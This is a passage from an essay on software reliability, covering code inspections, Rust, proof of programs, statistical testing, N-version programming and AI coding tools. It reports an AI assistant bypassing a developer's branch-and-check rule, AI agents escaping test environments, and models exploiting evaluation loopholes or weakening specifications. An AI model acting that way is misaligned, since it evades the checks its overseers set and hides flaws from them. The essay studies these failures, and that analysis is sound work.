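Fenton and colleagues made an exception to their complaint for inspections, which they called the cheapest and most effective way of finding faults, and one of the few matters on which the evidence agreed. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), describes how IBM ran them. A team of about four includes the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They follow five steps:

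1. Overview: the designer explains the design to the team.
2. Preparation: each member studies it alone, with a list of the errors that recent inspections have found most often.
3. Inspection: one member, usually the coder, talks through every piece of logic while the others look for errors. The moderator records each error, and nobody tries to solve it during the meeting.
4. Rework: the designer or coder corrects the errors.
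5. Follow-up: the moderator checks the corrections. If more than 5 percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan's sample report covers a program that processed names and dates. It lists a loop that ran one time too few and a design that did not allow for a full stop in a surname. He limited meetings to two hours, because people stopped noticing errors after that, and insisted that managers never use the results to judge a programmer's performance.

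One of his cases was a program of 4,439 statements at Aetna, an insurance company. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and the programmers' own testing found another eight. Nobody found any more in the acceptance test or in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82 percent of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, which was less than the 62 predicted by the company's estimating program. In one case at IBM, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. In another, part of a large operating system, they raised coding productivity by 23 percent. Inspected code there also had 38 percent fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser review led by the code's author.

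The percentages count only errors that somebody eventually found, so they make inspections look more thorough than they were. Fagan also warned that IBM's results depended on many factors and might not hold elsewhere. Still, an inspection produces a list of specific mistakes the team can fix, which is more direct evidence of value than a comparison between whole projects. Later researchers questioned whether reviewers need to meet, since meetings delay the work. Most reviewers now work separately, reading each change on a screen.

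### Methods built into tools

Inspections depend on people continuing to hold them, and Fagan noted that teams under pressure tended to postpone or skip them. Other methods lasted because programmers built them into tools.

High-level languages were the earliest of these. The overtime rule above is close to a line in such a language. In machine instructions, the rule would take several steps, such as fetching the hours from a numbered place in memory and subtracting 40. A compiler produces those steps, so the programmer no longer has to remember which number refers to which value.

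A version control system records each change to a program, with its author and date, and can restore any earlier version. Automated regression tests repeat old checks after every change. If the payroll program once underpaid overtime, its developers add a test to check that 45 hours at $20 an hour comes to $950. Such tests are very good at catching known faults that return, but they are little help against faults nobody has imagined.

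Memory-safe languages have the best recent figures. Suppose the payroll program sets aside room for 20 letters of a surname and receives 30. In C, an older language, a program that doesn't check the length may write the extra ten over whatever is next in memory, and an attacker can use this to take control of the machine. In Rust, a newer language, the program normally stops instead, and the compiler rejects many other dangerous uses of memory before the program runs.

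Google has been writing more of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. According to the security company ThreatDown, memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent over six years. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reports in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share dropped below 20 percent for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

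Vander Stoep also compares the languages' vulnerability rates. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had longer to search the older code. But even if the true rate for Rust were fifty times higher, it would be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++. Google fixed the Rust flaw before release, and a separate safeguard in Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

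Rust changes also spent 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google undid medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of developers, but it did not assign the language at random, so the harder work may have stayed in C++. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the common belief that safety slows developers down.

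### "No Silver Bullet"

By the mid-1980s, software companies could choose from many such methods, and sellers promised large gains from each new one. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

Brooks divided the work into two parts. The essential part is devising the complex conceptual structures that make up the software, and the accidental part is representing them in a programming language. For the payroll program, writing the overtime rule as code is accidental work. Deciding which employees qualify, and what happens when a night shift runs into a public holiday, is essential work, and those decisions have to be right whatever the programming language.

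The prediction follows from arithmetic. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of the total, a tool that removes only accidental work can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. When *a* is one half, the job can go at most twice as fast. A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks thought that high-level languages and other tools had already removed too much of the accidental work for that.

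The record of these methods is consistent with his view. Even Mills claimed only a factor of three at Skylab and five at the New York Times, where several methods were in use. Rust's thousandfold improvement applies to only one kind of flaw, and a Rust program can still calculate overtime pay incorrectly.

### When code is cheap

AI coding tools are a harder test, because they can do nearly all the accidental work. Early measurements of their effect conflicted. *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (Alenezi, 2026) cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a standard task about 56 percent faster. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) cites a randomized trial in which experienced developers, working on mature software they knew, were 19 percent slower with AI but believed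 they were 20 percent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are much weaker than today's, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. But the developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about testimonials.

In a more recent project of her own, Weber built a system for grading university exams, in which a model proposes a mark and the teacher accepts or changes it. An AI assistant wrote all the code, about 9,000 lines. The first version took three working days to build and graded a real class. By July 2026 the system had 804 automated tests.

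It was still hard to tell whether the system was right. Four features passed every test and then failed in use. Several of the tests had used stand-ins for the web browser and the language model, so they missed faults in how the real ones behaved. A worse defect made changes to one exam appear in another, and several hundred tests passed before a person noticed it on the screen. A report for students met its specification exactly but was no use, because the specification called for checkboxes and the students needed readable comments. Weber and colleagues conclude that code has become abundant and that progress is now limited by the difficulty of reliably evaluating whether a result is correct and meets the need.

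This is only one project, and it had an unusual advantage. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so she could judge a new version in minutes. Evaluation should limit progress more when those are three different people. Weber and colleagues also cite a company where a productivity drive doubled the output of code, which doubled the reviewers' workload. Alenezi's review covers a study of more than 450,000 code changes that AI agents submitted to public projects. The agents worked quickly, but maintainers accepted their changes less often than human developers' changes.

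As a result, some developers are returning to practices that seemed slow when people wrote the code. *Shift-Up* (Lipsanen, Kalliokoski and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of building an online snack bar with AI agents. One developer planned with the agent and then corrected its output, and 52 percent of that developer's prompts dealt with faults found by hand. Another first wrote requirements, 175 acceptance tests and records of design decisions. Only 9 percent of this developer's prompts dealt with such faults, but preparation took longer and development was slower. The comparison is only suggestive, because just one person used each approach and the second version was still unfinished.

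Weber found that written rules were not enough to control the assistant. On the fifth day she introduced a rule that every change must go through a separate branch and automatic checks before joining the main program, and the assistant bypassed it the same day. The next day she changed the tools so that the assistant could not write to the main program. Rust's compiler likewise enforces rules on human programmers instead of relying on them to comply.

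Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work has held up better than his assumption that tools would help mainly with the accidental work. Weber's assistant also drafted the requirements and proposed alternative designs for her to choose from. Faster coding changed the essential work too, because it had become quicker to build the students' report, dislike it and build it again than to work out in advance what they wanted. A tenfold gain is therefore plausible for a small system whose builder can tell at a glance whether it works. But someone still has to establish that an air traffic control system is safe, and faster coding shortens only part of that job.

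### What carries over to AI models

Some of these methods are useful for more than the ordinary code around a model. A reward is usually short enough to inspect the way Fagan's teams inspected code. A tester could have asked what simple tricks would earn a high score from OpenAI's Nerdy reward, though perhaps nobody would have guessed that mentioning goblins was one. Tracing such a habit to its source requires a record of past data and rewards, so both need version control as much as code does.

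Evaluations can serve as regression tests. A developer collects prompts on which an earlier model gave dangerous advice and runs them on each new version. The payroll test has one right answer, but a model's answers vary from run to run, so the developer measures a failure rate and needs statistics to interpret it. The prompts and grading rules also need review, because mistakes in them can hide a model's faults.

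None of this makes the model itself readable. The training text runs to trillions of words, so a reviewer can inspect only samples and the code that selected them. Comparing two versions of a program shows which lines changed, but comparing two models shows billions of slightly different numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the new model will do differently.

Information hiding works in the software around a model but not inside the model. The rest of Weber's system uses the model through a fixed set of requests, so she can replace Anthropic's model with OpenAI's, or with a stand-in for testing, without changing anything else. But two of the failures her tests missed came from the real model's responses, one cut short and the other empty. Parnas's boundaries protect the rest of a program only when someone can specify how the module behind them will behave. The network has no such boundaries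 inside it, because training may adjust any parameter to improve any answer.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, offers a partial substitute. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, then strengthen or suppress them and see how the model's answers change. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers and even claimed to be the bridge. That is good evidence that the pattern affects what the model writes. But Anthropic said it had found only a small part of the concepts the model had learned, and a list of concepts does not explain how the model combines them. Parnas could decide in advance which module would store the letters and stop other modules from accessing them directly, whereas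 interpretability researchers have to discover what the parts of a finished network do, and it may not have parts that anyone can separate.

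## Why did mathematical proof of programs stay rare, and is AI changing that?

Dijkstra's remedy for the crisis was to write structured programs and prove them correct. Programmers adopted structured programming, but very few wrote the proofs that he and the British computer scientist Tony Hoare had hoped for. A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, usually checked by computer, that a program meets its specification in every case. Dijkstra said in his 1972 Turing Award lecture that only proof could significantly raise confidence in a program. For decades, proof cost far more than most customers would pay. AI is now making it much cheaper, but deciding what to prove remains difficult.

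### What a program proof is

In 1969 Hoare introduced a way of stating what a piece of program achieves, now called a Hoare triple:

{P} program {Q}

It means that if condition P is true when the program starts, and the program finishes, then condition Q is true at the end. One of Hoare's own examples, slightly rewritten here, divides a whole number x by another, y, using only subtraction:

```
{ x ≥ 0 and y > 0 }
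q = 0
r = x
while r ≥ y:
    r = r − y
    q = q + 1
{ x = q × y + r  and  0 ≤ r < y }
```

If x is 17 and y is 5, the loop runs three times and leaves a quotient q of 3 and a remainder r of 2. A test can confirm that case, but there are endless others. To cover them all, the programmer looks for a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that x = q × y + r and r ≥ 0. The proof then goes as follows:

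1. Before the loop, q is 0 and r is x, so the invariant says that x = 0 × y + x and x ≥ 0, which is true.
2. The computer makes another pass only if r ≥ y, so r is still at least 0 after losing y. The pass changes q × y + r into (q + 1) × y + (r − y), which is the same number, so it still equals x.
3. The loop stops only when r < y. Adding that to the invariant gives Q.

The programmer still has to show that the loop stops, which follows because each pass lowers r by at least 1 and r never goes below 0. If y were 0, the loop would run for ever, but the triple would still be true because it only covers runs that finish.

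The specification matters as much as the proof. If someone forgot to write "r < y" in the last line, a program that only set q to 0 and r to x would meet the specification without dividing anything.

### The attack of 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is the best-known attack on program proof. It argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own words and used the result elsewhere, not because somebody has written out every logical step. Mistakes are common before a proof has been through this process. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. In 1945, *Time* magazine announced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but the solution turned out to be wrong.

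"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argued that a program's proof would never find readers willing to check it. Its example was a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which nobody would sketch on a napkin for a friend. Without such readers, it argued, people could only accept the proof on faith.

Their other objections did not depend on readers. A requirement starts as an informal wish and a program is formal, so at some point a person has to translate one into the other without a proof. Real specifications are also long and change constantly. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 rates of pay. Changing one line of a program might mean proving the whole thing again. Designers who trusted a proof might also leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors,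 reasoning that verified programs should not have any.

Leslie Lamport, an American computer scientist who wrote to the journal in reply, thought the paper made some excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In his comments on that *Letter to the Editor*, he complains that the paper contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts held, though he concedes there were quite a few of them.

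The argument about readers is much weaker now, because a checking program can follow 20,000 tedious lines without skipping any. People then need to trust only the checker, which can be fairly small. De Millo and colleagues had considered automatic verifiers, but predicted that for any real program the answer would always be "NOT VERIFIED". Their point about informal requirements has held up much better. Shaw made it again in 2026, observing that most assurance methods deal with the code's specification and few with whether that specification captures what people need.

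### VIPER

A British microprocessor soon became the subject of a legal dispute over the meaning of "proof". In the 1980s, a team of three at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a defence laboratory, designed a simple chip called VIPER for systems on which lives depended. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they described the chip at four levels of detail, from a top level stating what each instruction should do to a bottom level specifying the individual logic gates. If they could prove that each level correctly implemented the one above, that would guarantee that the gate design met the top-level specification.

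John Cullyer, who led the team, proved the link between the top two levels by hand in three weeks. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University then redid the proof with a theorem-proving program, which took six months and more than a million logical steps. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, write that she found blatant errors in the second-level description. For example, it had the processor check the legality of the previous instruction when fetching a new one. Cullyer's hand proof had missed these errors. The chips did not have them, because the team had written the second-level description only for the proof.

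Cohn next tried to connect the top level to the third. She gave up in 1988 after more than seven million steps, when finishing would have taken much more work for little research interest. For the link to the gates, the team simulated the circuits with more than 6,000 input patterns but never proved that these covered every case.

By then VIPER was on sale. In their 1987 paper, the team described using mathematics to prove that the gates conformed to the specification, but made clear that part of the proof was unfinished. Advertisers and the technical press were less careful. A defence minister expected to see the chip in critical military equipment from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament. Cohn warned in print that "correct" meant only that one description matched another, which left open whether the top description was what the designers wanted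 and whether the physical chip matched the bottom one.

NASA commissioned a review of the evidence from Brock and Hunt, who worked for an American firm that was developing its own verified processor. They concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They also found that the top-level specification omitted several safety features, including the chip's ability to halt when its memory failed to respond, so even a complete proof from that specification would have left them unproved.

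Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed the technology, sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no judge ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof. In May 1991, according to Hansard (1991), the ministry spoke of a "debate among theoreticians", said nobody had found an error in the design, and disclosed that none of its own safety-critical systems used the chip.

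The ministry had a point, since VIPER was probably the most closely examined microprocessor on the market. But customers had heard that it came with a proof, most of which did not exist. Charter's losses had other causes as well. MacKenzie reports that many buyers found the chip too slow and simple, and preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. Verifying a processor has since become far easier. The University of Oxford says that its work on CHERIoT-Ibex, a recent processor designed for security, began as a third-year undergraduate's project.

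### Reliable without proof

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) conceded that the disasters he and others had warned of when arguing for proof had mostly not happened. He cited an analysis by MacKenzie of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only about ten of these deaths, most of them from overdoses in radiation treatment. Telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year, and had become more dependable.

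Hoare answered that programmers had done what other engineers do. Managers made designers defend their work to experienced colleagues before starting the next stage. Good teams treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in their methods as well as in the program. They also over-engineered, as a builder makes a beam at least twice as strong as it needs to be. Cheap memory let them check for conditions that should never arise and restart a system quickly when it failed. In some systems, small programs that looked for implausible data and reset it raised the average time between crashes from hours to months. This was acceptable for telephone exchanges, where losing an occasional call did little harm, but Hoare would not have recommended it for air traffic control.

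Programmers also fixed the bugs that people ran into. To explain why this worked well, Hoare supposed that users of a mature system report 100 new errors a year, each of which would come up only once in 5,000 years. The system must then contain about 500,000 such errors. Correcting every reported error for a thousand years would remove only a fifth of them, but users would hardly notice the rest, because the frequent errors were corrected early on.

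He thought theory had helped indirectly, through ideas that programmers used every day without proving anything. People who studied how to prove programs had shown why structured programming and information hiding made programs easier to reason about. They had also developed data types, which let a compiler reject a program that tries to multiply a name by a date.

The count of deaths is weak evidence for such a large claim because it leaves out deaths that nobody traced to software. Hoare's calculation also assumes that users come across errors by chance, but an attacker searches for the error that would turn up by chance once in 5,000 years and triggers it at will. Security was therefore a good reason to return to proof, at least for the small pieces of code that protect everything else.

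### seL4 and CompCert

One such piece is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices each program can use. In 2009 a group in Sydney completed a proof that the C code of its kernel, seL4, does exactly what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the job:

| | seL4 in 2009 |
|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language |
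| Code the proof covered | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, written by people and checked by computer |
| Total work, from design to proof | about 25 person-years |
| Bugs found before the main proof work | 16 |
| Bugs found during it | 144 |

The proof was therefore nearly 27 times as long as the code it covered. The group thought it could repeat the work in less than ten person-years, because much of the original effort had gone into new tools. It also estimated that conventional high-security certification, at a rule-of-thumb $1,000 per line, would have cost $8.7 million and provided less assurance. Proof was still too expensive for ordinary software. Even if the work grew only in proportion to length, a million lines at the original rate would take almost 2,900 person-years.

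Later work on seL4 tested the fear that every change would mean starting the proof again. The group wanted to prove that seL4 could also stop one program from learning another's secrets, and had to change the specification to do so. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the whole effort at about 41 person-months. The group spent almost half of that changing the specification and repairing the existing proofs, which was a lot of work but far less than the original proof took. Klein and colleagues also note that their model of the kernel does not include time, so a program might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

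CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program does. Leroy estimated in 2009 that the work took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Coq. The best test of CompCert came from Csmith, a program that Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including many in the compilers that most programmers used.

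They found a few in CompCert too, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. After those were fixed, they found no case in six years of computing time where CompCert produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested with that result. CompCert does less than the other compilers to make programs fast, which leaves fewer places for bugs, but the contrast is still some of the best evidence that proof works. Unlike most evidence for programming methods, it came from people who had not developed the method and were trying to make the compiler fail.

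### Proofs written by AI

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was 85 times as long as the original seL4 proof. At the pace of the original seL4 project, people would have needed more than 2,000 person-years to write it. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on November 25.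 Because computers checked the proof, nobody had to read all 17 million lines to know that the theorem was true.

Proof suits AI because the checker rejects every invalid step. A model can make thousands of failed attempts without wasting a person's time, and the checker's verdict also makes a good reward for training. Results for programs were already promising in 2025, when Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs (*A Benchmark for Vericoding*). The models succeeded on 82 percent of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many steps automatically, on 44 percent in a version of Rust and on 27 percent in Lean. However, most of the problems were short, and the models didn't have to write the specifications themselves.

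The Riemann hypothesis was also an unusually good target because mathematicians have agreed on what it means since the nineteenth century and can state it in a line or two. A kernel's specification runs to thousands of lines, and somebody has to decide whether it describes the right behavior.

Two recent disputes about verified software concern how much the word "verified" covers. Succinct Labs makes SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 it announced a joint effort with the security firm Nethermind to verify all the system's core "chips", or components, in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in the system and explains that the verification had established strong security properties for certain parts. As with VIPER, calling the system "verified" made it easy to assume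 more than that.

The other dispute, a bitter one, concerns libcrux, a library of cryptographic code. Its developers wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified parts. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two of them in the mathematical specification and one in a proof that the documentation described as complete. This is only one side's account. But a proof cannot reveal a mistake in its own specification, so specification errors like the two alleged here would survive even if proofs became easy to produce.

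AI could make this problem worse. A model that writes the specification as well as the program and the proof can succeed by making the specification too weak, as in the division example without "r < y". Bengio and colleagues found that models exploit loopholes in evaluations, so this is a realistic worry. People will still have to read and argue about specifications, much as De Millo and colleagues thought they had to read proofs, though specifications are usually shorter than proofs.

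### What AI developers could prove

Easier proof would help AI developers most with the ordinary code around a model. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from test environments in 2026, they crossed a boundary that a developer can define precisely, by listing the files the program inside may change and the addresses it may contact, and forbidding everything else. A proof like seL4's could show that the software enforces such a rule, as long as the hardware works and somebody has set the permissions correctly. Such a proof would not stop an agent with permission to send email from sending a harmful one.

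Proving something about the model itself is much harder. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, such as how the networks rate taking no action when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, while the largest models have billions of parameters. Faster methods might narrow that gap, but they would still need a precise statement of what to prove. The researchers could state their properties in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write a comparable formula for "gives no dangerous medical advice", because that depends on the patient, the question and what the person does next.

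The most ambitious response is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. ARIA, a British government agency, has funded research on it. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification under that model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Because the specification concerns outcomes in the world, developers don't have to define good behaviour for every conversation.

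Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they found elsewhere in AI safety. But they object that it covers only three of the eight steps that engineers of critical systems follow: describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verifying the result. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis (working out what could go wrong), checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, or making the overall case that the system is safe. They consider these the most important and failure-prone steps, though they acknowledge that the proposal may take them for granted.

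The chemical reactor Leveson describes shows why the omission matters. It overheated because a fault signal made the program freeze its controls just after catalyst had been added, which kept the flow of cooling water low. A world model could predict the temperature from the valve settings, and the specification could set a maximum. A verifier would then reject the program, but only if somebody had thought to include a fault at that moment. Finding cases like that is hazard analysis, which a proof cannot do.

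The proposal is more practical for a reactor than for a chatbot, because engineers know which temperatures and pressures are dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a separate protection system in nuclear plants keeps pressure, temperature and flow within a safe range without detailed measurements of the core. Similarly, an AI model could run a plant with a small, verified program ready to override it. A general-purpose model has no such short list of measurements, and its developer does not know what equipment customers will connect it to.

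## How much can testing and redundancy show?

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, its developers depend largely on tests. Dijkstra warned the Rome conference in 1969 that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Still, a million successful tests are better evidence than ten, and statistics can estimate how much better. The estimates are useful for ordinary systems but discouraging for those that must almost never fail. Some engineers hoped to do better by running several separately written programs at once, but programmers working apart turned out to make many of the same mistakes, as do AI models.

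### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. Testers run it n times under conditions that match real use, and no run affects another. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, that chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

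p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The result is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability. The true probability may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. The usual target for the most critical systems on an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To support that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take about 340 years.

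If an AI agent completes a thousand test tasks without doing anything harmful, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent, so it could still cause about 3,000 failures in a million uses. If each of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week gave it one task, the bound would allow about two million failures a week.

### Life-critical software

In the early 1990s, two papers applied this reasoning to software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought few projects could afford to test more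 than ten copies.

Programmers also fix the bugs they find, so one could measure how fast a program is improving and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first correction and on less than 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

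Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Early testing finds the frequent bugs and leaves the rare ones that Hoare described.

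They also asked what a clean record should lead a reasonable person to expect. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an observer begins by finding every failure rate λ equally plausible, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). The clean record makes high rates less believable, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the rates gives the observer's chance of seeing at least t more hours without failure:

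t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give the system an even chance of lasting another thousand, and only about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that nobody begins in such complete ignorance. So they worked out how confident an engineer would have to be beforehand to conclude, after testing a system for a thousand hours, that it had an even chance of lasting a million. In their example, the engineer had to put that chance at about 46 percent before the test. The test added only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the engineer's confidence had to come from something other than the test.

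Another source of evidence is the record of the people who built the system. If all ten of a company's previous systems met their targets, and an observer started with no opinion of its methods, a similar calculation gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next system will succeed. That is a good reason to hire the company, but it is far below the certainty required for a one-in-a-billion target. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

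### N-version programming

Hardware engineers have long built reliable machines from less reliable parts by duplicating the parts. Duplicating a program does not help in the same way, because every copy contains the same bugs. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles and L. Chen proposed N-version programming instead. Several teams separately write their own versions of a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

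If each of three versions of a program has a probability p of one in a million of failing on a given run, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3p², or three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system running once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail together, the system's failure rate could be almost anything up to about 1 percent per hour. Engineers were already relying on a simpler form of redundancy in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long.

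*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile against an incoming object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

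Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 cases. The actual number was 1,255, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

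About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact mathematics this makes no difference, but in borderline cases a computer's rounding can change the answer. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle they formed could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either mistake. Students at both universities made the shared errors, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several.

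Programs can fail together even if their programmers make mistakes independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each program fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails once in a thousand runs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million runs. But each has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard input, so both fail on one hard input in a hundred. They therefore fail together once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini gave this as one reason why using separate teams cannot guarantee that programs will fail independently.

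Avizienis and some of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used students who worked casually, a small problem and too few tests, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. The critics had also counted identical faults, but two versions can defeat a vote by failing on the same input even if their faults differ. Nobody at UCLA had tested whether versions failed independently, but a NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, did test this and rejected independence, as Knight and Leveson had.

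The critics were right that nobody had tried the experiment with professional teams, although the critics' own programmers were also students. Voting did help. On average, a group of three programs gave a wrong majority or no majority on about 40 cases in a million, compared with 700 failures for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for three would have been about one in a million. Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless, but they objected to calculating its reliability by assuming independent failures, an assumption that had failed the test, and then relying on the result where lives were at stake.

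A better experiment could not have justified assuming that versions fail independently in the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli gave the example of three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in ten million hours. Engineers could test them for a century and most likely never see two fail at once. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate the rate of joint failures at three in ten billion hours, which is over 300 times too low.

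### AI models that share mistakes

N-version programming was also expensive, since five versions cost about five times as much to write as one. AI coding agents have removed most of that expense. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language on Knight and Leveson's specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests and went on to the million-test run. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

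Most of the trouble came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions worked out the circle that passes through all three points, but that is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Three points almost in a line, for example, lie on a very large circle but fit inside a much smaller one. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents.

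Ron and colleagues see their results as strong support for N-version programming, because voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures. Voting protected very well against that program, because the other two in any group could outvote it, but did very little about the mistake that many programs shared. About a third of the possible groups still failed, on an average of 416 cases each, almost as many as the worst group's 419.

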